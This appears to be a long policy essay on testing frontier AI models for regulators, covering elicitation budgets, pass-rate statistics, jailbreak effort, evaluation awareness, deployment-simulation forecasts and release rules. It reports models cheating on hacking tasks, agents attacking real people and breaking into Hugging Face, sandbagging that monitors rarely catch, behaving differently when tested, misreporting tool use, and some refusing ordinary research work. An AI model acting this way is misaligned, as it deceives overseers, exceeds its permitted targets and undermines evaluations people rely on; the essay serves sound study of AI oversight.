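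Testers therefore have to find out whether a model has stopped improving. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the end of the test:

$$g = \frac{S(B) - S(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $B$ is the token budget, $S(B)$ is the success rate at that budget, and $g$ is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a $g$ below 1 as nearly flat. If a model solves 40% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 43% within 50 million, $g$ is about 10, so its score is well short of its ceiling. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

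Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the token budget it is given in the test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the 80% time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. If a regulator set the threshold at one working day, these models would fall below it with the smaller budget and exceed it with the larger one.

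Larger token budgets are often affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, which criminals could also afford. Running 100 tasks five times each would then cost about $5,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Further gains get expensive, because each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. At that rate, another 50 million tokens would add only about 5 percentage points.

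A pass can also overstate what a model can do. The Decoder reports that all five models in an AISI study sometimes cheated on hacking tasks by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Feedback can inflate scores too. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, further attempts added 25 points, compared with 9 when the models had to judge for themselves. A hacker gets such feedback from the target computer, but in many other fields nobody would mark each answer.

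Set-up errors can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In November 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The model took over the network in all 12 attempts, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an error had given it a head start. A bug can also stop a model from solving a task it could otherwise solve. AISI increasingly reads test transcripts as well as counting passes, and any report that gives only a pass rate deserves less trust.

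Strong elicitation also makes the tests more dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one cyber test took unauthorised action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI resumed most testing after tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. Any law that requires such tests should require similar precautions.

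### Testing the safeguards

AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Testers then need to turn the safeguards back on and test how hard they are to bypass.

According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that defeated the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. Safeguards that an expert can defeat in six hours offer little protection. Most criminals lack that expertise, but they can copy a jailbreak once someone publishes it.

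Measuring the effort needed to jailbreak a model is more informative than a simple pass or fail, which would be useless because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of malicious request.

Developers often publish refusal rates. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures are needed, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first. But users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a regulator should give more weight to what Beam can do without them.

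### Testing propensities

To measure propensity, testers give a model a realistic job and an opportunity to misbehave, then see whether it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Another model played the human user and simulated the results whenever the assistant ran a program or opened a file.

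The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the method, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model. In one kind of scenario, the assistant had to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and could sabotage the project by doing the work badly.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. Open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because staff know the work hasn't been done.

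The researchers had told the model playing the user to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes turned harmless tasks into suspicious ones, which led to more refusals. This weakness in the method is hard to avoid. They also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it predicts with high confidence that nobody will catch it. Clean results for one generation of models also don't carry over to the next. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

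### A score of 60% and a threshold of 65%

Suppose a developer has set a threshold of 65% on a test of 100 tasks, and the model solves 60. The usual approximation for the 95% range is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate and $n$ is the number of tasks. With $\hat{p} = 0.6$ and $n = 100$, the margin is 0.096, so the range is about 50% to 70%. If the testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true success rate. Since 65% lies inside this one, the test can't settle whether the model is above or below the threshold. They would need about 370 tasks to reduce the margin to 5 points.

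The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters, that success on one is independent of success on another, and that the scoring is correct. Real tests often violate the second assumption. If the 100 tasks came in 20 groups of five near-copies, the test would give little more information than 20 separate tasks, and the range would widen to about 39% to 81%. Running the same tasks again doesn't solve this, because it measures the model's consistency on those tasks rather than its ability on new ones. The range also doesn't account for poor elicitation, which can easily matter more than chance.

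When a model makes very few attempts at a test, its true success rate remains very uncertain. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones are consistent with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, using an exact method that suits small numbers. Rankings of models can be just as uncertain. The blog monkfrom.earth gives AISI's scores on expert tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, with a margin of 8.0 points, and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, with a margin of 8.7. The 2.8-point gap is smaller than either margin, so these scores don't establish that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking.

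For a dangerous capability, it is sensible to treat a model as having reached the threshold unless the whole uncertainty range around its score lies below that threshold. This also gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, since a small test could produce a range so wide that a harmless model is treated as dangerous.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Safeguard and propensity tests often end with no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

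$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Testers would need 3 million clean trials to bring that limit down to 1,000.

The approximation works well for large numbers of trials and acceptably for small ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, compared with the 25% that the approximation gives.

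The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 600,000 in a billion. The assumption about real use is the hardest to satisfy, because some users look for ways around the model's safeguards. If GPT-5.5 had refused ten thousand ordinary harmful requests, that test would not have revealed the jailbreak AISI found in six hours. The rule is therefore useful for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, but it can't set a limit on how often deliberate attacks succeed.

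### Saturated tests, short tests and the wrong version

A test becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that limit because without it the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes sense for comparing models over the years, but a regulator who used the capped result to judge one model would underestimate that model's abilities.

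Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a wide gap between the two models.

New tests don't stay hard for long. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. AISI had expected the range to stay hard for much longer. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, which would make the tests harder and more realistic.

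Too little time can produce a false pass, just as too few tokens can. GPT-6 Astra's median time to take over Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of the successful runs as failures. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over only four days, from 10 to 13 November. That was long enough to find the danger because the model was fast, with a median of 15.4 hours, but a slower model might have looked safe. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the time each attempt needs.

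Finally, the model testers examine may not be the one customers get. AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before its training was complete. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. That difference alone could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the newer version.

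Safeguards can change at the last minute too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI found the jailbreak, but AISI couldn't check the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. Testing rules should require developers to identify the exact version of the model and safeguards that each result describes, and to let testers repeat their most important tests on the version that goes on sale.

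## Judging whether test results will hold after release

Suppose testers examine the exact version of a model that will be released, and it misbehaves in 1 trial in 1,000. To estimate from that figure how often the model will misbehave once people are using it, a regulator has to assume that it will behave much as it did in the test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, states this assumption formally. Let $\pi(a \mid x, r)$ be the probability that a model takes action $a$ on task $x$ in setting $r$, where the setting is either a test or real use. The inference from test to use requires that

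$$\pi(a \mid x, \text{test}) \approx \pi(a \mid x, \text{use})$$

Testers observe only how a model behaves during testing. If the model can pick up a reliable cue about whether it is being tested, it can behave differently after release, and further tests only measure its behavior during testing more precisely.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's results in tests and in the real world an "evaluation gap". One reason they give is that many tests don't measure the ability they claim to measure. For example, a model can often answer a multiple-choice question by using a shortcut, which makes its score too high. Models have also underperformed on purpose in experiments, which makes their scores too low. Researchers call this sandbagging.

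Even a sound test may not predict how a model will behave with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable versions.

Testers also can't anticipate everything people will do with a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have got past this training just by rewording the request. Careful test design can fix a bad multiple-choice question, but finding the uses that testers overlooked requires evidence from real use.

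### Detecting a test and mentioning it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, or detect it and still behave as it would have otherwise, in which case the result is still valid. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a model detects a test, whether it mentions the test, and whether it changes its behaviour.

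*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the person wanted a useful answer or was assessing the model. It used the questions that worked best for each model, up to five from a pool of 20. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest commercial model from each company did better than its predecessors.

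These scores measure how well models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, since a model that fails when asked probably won't spot a test unasked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Small differences between models mean little, because the choice of questions alone could change a score by up to 0.08.

Models also show signs of recognizing tests when nobody asks them whether they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases. In one, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

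Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, does not always appear in the text the model produces, so counting explicit mentions underestimates it. The counts can still be high. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable. A regulator should accept an evaluator's decision to withhold an assessment for this reason, but shouldn't treat it as a pass.

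### When recognition changes behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like settings and $P_D$ is how often it occurs in ordinary use. In their example, a model secretly works against its instructions in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If test conditions suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points, then $ED$ is −20 points and the rate in use is 25%. The model passed the test but breaks the limit.

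An average benchmark score can't show whether a model behaves more safely when a question looks like a test. Suppose half the questions look like tests and half look like real requests. A model that behaves safely on all the test-like questions and none of the others scores 50%, and so does a model that behaves safely on half of each kind.

A success in a capability test proves that the model has the skill, even if it behaves differently after release. Test results are less reliable for estimating how often a model misbehaves, because the rate may be different in use. They are least reliable for showing that the rate is below a safe limit, particularly for deception and other behaviour that a model might suppress when it detects a test.

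There is good evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to take fewer covert actions. The training seemed to work, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that recognising the test accounts for at least part of the measured improvement, so the result can't establish that the models became safer in use.

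Other studies find small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they would have otherwise. It adds that the studies it reviews used only English.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models the same harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18% of the original requests, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the answer. The "real" framing made the models slightly safer, whereas it should have made them less safe if they behaved well only for graders. How well models detected tests, how much their behaviour changed and how well researchers could control it were weakly related,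 and only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant.

Nayan and colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion weights, much smaller than the leading ones. Also, a model told that a situation is real may not believe it. Together, the studies suggest that models often recognise tests, and that this usually changes their behaviour only a little but can change it a lot in some models. A regulator therefore can't use a detection score to correct a test result, and needs to compare behaviour in the two settings for each model and each kind of behaviour.

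Sandbagging undermines even capability tests, which otherwise at least show what a model can do. A model that hid its skill at biology could receive weaker safeguards than it needed. MindStudio reports that when OpenAI's researchers told GPT-6 Astra to give worse answers than it could and to conceal this, monitoring systems rarely caught it. A lack of warnings from the monitors is therefore poor evidence that a low score is genuine, though the experiment didn't show that the model sandbags without instructions. Further training is a better check than monitoring, but it requires access to the weights.

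### Making tests more realistic

Some of the cues that let a model recognize a test are easy to remove. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of research sabotage, Souly and colleagues tried to make both the scenarios and the simulation realistic. They copied Claude Code's tools and message formats and checked the result against records of their own staff using the real product.

On ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use. The best model picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because these were more sensitive and had higher stakes than ordinary work.

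Testers can fix an unconvincing file system, but a test of whether a model will sabotage safety research has to give it a chance to do so, and such chances are rare in daily use. Souly and colleagues point out that this may be less of a problem than it seems, because a model that met the same situation in real use would probably suspect a test there too, and might behave the same way. That reasoning works only if the test situation closely resembles the real one.

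Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning. A regulator who ranked the models by these figures would therefore reward GPT-5's developer for showing testers less.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid most artificial cues by starting from conversations that really happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

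1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs, and record that rate as their forecast.
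5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% rate for real conversations. The model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

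### How close the forecasts came

Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, for example, a typical forecast might have been 15 or 6.7. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Rate after release | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
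|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The forecast for extremism was too low but correctly predicted a rise. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, recorded no extremist answers from either model. Across three releases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

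A forecast also has to be more accurate than simply assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. That assumption would have come closer than the simulation for harassment and emotional reliance. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. But it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases a regulator most needs to know about.

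The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence somewhat. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before the researchers had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts didn't beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts beat the difficult prompts, but the researchers later corrected two errors in their comparison data, which narrowed the advantage. Williams and colleagues say they no longer count this result as confirmation.

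The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main difference, but it has not yet shown that the fix improves the next set of forecasts.

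The automated audit has less evidence to support it. Its single success involved a fairly common fault, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found this fault before release if OpenAI had been using the audit then.

### Rare events, new tools and new users

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real ones. Catastrophic failures are likely to be rare, so even a good forecast of everyday misbehaviour can't replace testers who deliberately try to cause them.

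Old conversations also contain no requests for tools that didn't exist yet. Testing agents is difficult too, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' responses. In a trial with 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, OpenAI gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the extra material, the rate was 11.6%.

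OpenAI now uses such simulations for new models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports one with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's programmers aren't typical customers, so the improvement may differ elsewhere.

The ChatGPT study also left out many users. It excluded business accounts, companies that build on the model through the API, conversations with attached files, and everyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. People also change what they ask for when a model gets better. A forecast based on students' essay questions is little help in predicting how the next model will behave when connected to a hospital's records.

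Finally, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise some kinds of deception. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers are less able to detect its misbehaviour. If that trend continues, forecasts of deception could look better only because the graders miss more of it. Checking the forecasts against real traffic after release wouldn't expose the problem, since the same graders would miss the same kinds of deception there.

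### What a regulator can ask for

For each important claim about how a model behaves, a regulator can ask the developer to report how often the behaviour occurred in tests and in replayed or real conversations. The developer should also report how often the model recognised that it was being tested, and how much of its reasoning the testers could read. If the situation has never occurred in real use, no comparison is possible, and the developer should limit its claim to the test. For example, it can honestly say "The model did not sabotage research in our simulations", but it would need more evidence to leave out "in our simulations".

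Outsiders can use public chat data to make rough forecasts of how a model will misbehave after release. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from public data were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. Errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related misbehaviour than for other kinds. Evaluators working inside a company could get much better forecasts from its recent private data, and could protect users' privacy by not taking copies away.

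Forecasts are useful to a regulator only if somebody checks them. A developer should lodge its forecasts and grading instructions with the regulator before release, and an outside evaluator should score them afterwards. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from 7 to 21 days after release, which is soon enough to act on. One suitable score, which OpenAI used, is

$$-\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

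where $p$ is the forecast rate and $K$ is the number of failures in $N$ replies. Lower is better. On average, a developer gets its best score by forecasting the rate it really expects, so it gains nothing by shading the figure up or down. The regulator should also look at the factor by which each forecast was wrong, because an average can hide one very large miss. A developer with a poor record should have to allow a wider margin for error next time. The penalty should be for hiding or altering a forecast, since punishing every honest miss would encourage developers to forecast only what is easy.

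Staged release lets a developer observe real use before everyone has the model. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and continued testing before releasing it more widely. Early users are often hand-picked partners, who may be more careful than the public, and a developer can't learn how teenagers will use a model from a preview for security firms. Developers should therefore widen access in steps and compare the forecast rate with the observed rate at each step.

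Developers should also retest models after updates, including changes to standing instructions, tools and safeguards, because a forecast made at launch can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was on the market than between successive models, though changes in use contributed to this as well as updates.

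Failures in the field should lead to new tests as well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra often recognises tests, so OpenAI should also report how often the model recognised this one, and whether the result holds when the same kind of task comes from real work.

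## Deciding whether a model may be released

After the testers have reported and the developer has submitted its forecasts, somebody has to decide whether to release the model. Often the evidence won't settle the question. If the threshold is 65% and a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could be above or below the threshold, so the decision depends on who has to prove what.

### Four decision rules

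Most laws let the developer decide whether to release a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules abroad, finds the same duties repeatedly: keep and publish a safety framework, assess the model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. A developer that meets these duties still makes the final decision. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the public, partly because it thought them too good at getting past cyber defences. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, because it had more confidence in its safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Both decisions may have been right, but Anthropic did not need anyone else's approval for either.

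Under a notification rule, the developer tells the government before release, and officials who object can only use persuasion, which is sometimes enough. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a developer that previewed its new models to officials in June and, at their request, released them first to a small group of partners. Officials had no formal power to require this, but two weeks earlier they had caused a competitor to switch off its best models.

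A stronger rule lets the government block a model that it can show is dangerous. The strongest rule, prior approval, keeps a model off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe enough.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | The developer satisfies itself | The developer chooses | SB 53 |
| Notification | Nobody; officials can only persuade | The developer chooses | Executive Order 14409's review, if the developer takes part |
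| Government may block | The government shows danger | The model goes out | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
| Prior approval | The developer shows adequate safety | The model waits | New medicines |

The main attraction of prior approval is that it puts the burden of proof on developers, who know the most about their models. But developers who can't fully predict what their models will do can't prove them safe. Officials would have to refuse nearly every model or accept a standard set of tests as proof, and a dangerous model could pass those tests. Officials would also tend to be too cautious, because the public would blame them if a model they approved caused a disaster but would rarely hear about a useful model they had delayed.

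A law can separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to prove the case. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to run the tests, hand over the results and give assessors access. To block the release, the government would then have to show from that evidence that the model was too dangerous. This would keep developers from avoiding a finding of danger by not testing, without requiring them to prove that no danger exists.

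### False alarms and missed dangers

A test result alone may not be strong enough proof for the government to block a model. Suppose that 1 candidate model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged models (about 32%) are dangerous. Of the 860 that pass, 5 (about 0.6%) are dangerous.

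Let $B$ be the cost of blocking a safe model and $H$ the average cost of releasing a dangerous one. Blocking every flagged model is worthwhile if

$$45H > 95B$$

which means that $H$ has to be more than about 2.1 times $B$. Holding back the models that passed as well is worthwhile only if $5H > 855B$, so $H$ would have to be more than 171 times $B$.

If keeping a safe model off the market for a few months costs $200 million, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of doing $50 billion of damage, then $H$ is $5 billion, or 25 times $B$. At these values, a regulator should block the flagged models and release the rest, even though two thirds of the models it blocks will be safe.

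A court that required a model to be more likely dangerous than not would block none of these models on the test result alone, because only 32% of flagged models are dangerous. A second test with the same error rates would flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and 10 of the 95 safe ones, so about 81% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. Running the second test takes time, which is a good reason to hold a model briefly after the first flag and block it for longer only after the second. However, the second test would also clear four or five of the dangerous models that the first one flagged.

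This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A dangerous model may well pass both if it recognises that it is being tested, or if the testers elicit its abilities badly. Nobody knows what share of candidates are dangerous. If it were 1 in 200, only about 4% of flagged models would be dangerous, and blocking them would be worthwhile only if $H$ were more than 22 times $B$.

### The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risk

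The FRONTIER Act would make assessors do a similar sum. A developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The bill gives no formula, but the natural reading is

$$\sum_i p_i B_i > \sum_j q_j H_j$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of a benefit worth $B_i$, and $q_j$ is the chance of a catastrophe that costs $H_j$.

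Suppose a model's expected benefits come to $9 billion. It has a 1% chance of contributing to a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage, and a 0.01% chance of contributing to a pandemic that does $10 trillion. The expected harm is $0.5 billion plus $1 billion, so the model passes easily. But if the chance of the pandemic is really 0.1%, the expected harm is $10.5 billion and the model fails. The result depends on the chance of the pandemic, which is the number assessors know least about. As with any deliberate attack, they can't use clean trials to tell whether that chance is 0.01% or 0.1%.

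The result also depends on what the model is compared with. If an existing model already provides $8.5 billion of the benefits without the pandemic risk, the new one adds only $0.5 billion of benefit and at least $1 billion of expected harm. The bill doesn't specify whether assessors should count a model's total benefits or only what it adds, and developers will prefer the total. The test also doesn't take into account who gets the benefits, so a developer and its customers could receive nearly all of the $9 billion while other people bore the risk.

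The test applies when an IVO assesses a very large developer. Failing it would not in itself stop a release, because only an imminent catastrophic risk has to be reported to the Secretary of Commerce.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has tried blocking models once, without a statute written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

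According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both were hard to justify. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it had none. A rule about particular countries' spies is also an odd basis for cutting off everyone in Canada. An Anthropic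 customer with employees there sued, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

The government was worried about a jailbreak that reportedly gave access to Fable 5's full hacking abilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that models already on the market posed the same risks, and that the jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

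AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a jailbreak's importance depends on how much it lets people do and how easily others can copy it. Neither side published enough information for outsiders to judge this.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. He ended the requirement for both models by letter on 30 June, 18 days after it began. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter.

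Just Security collects much of the criticism of the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" because the same administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. Allied governments lost a tool that many were using to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw AI becoming more politicised, though he added that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed "fear mongering" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

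In the government's defence, it acted within days on what may have been a serious danger, and it had no better tool. A law designed for the purpose could have let it restrict risky requests instead of restricting access by users' nationality.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement.

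The bill has an unusual definition of an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which is one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster need not be close. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

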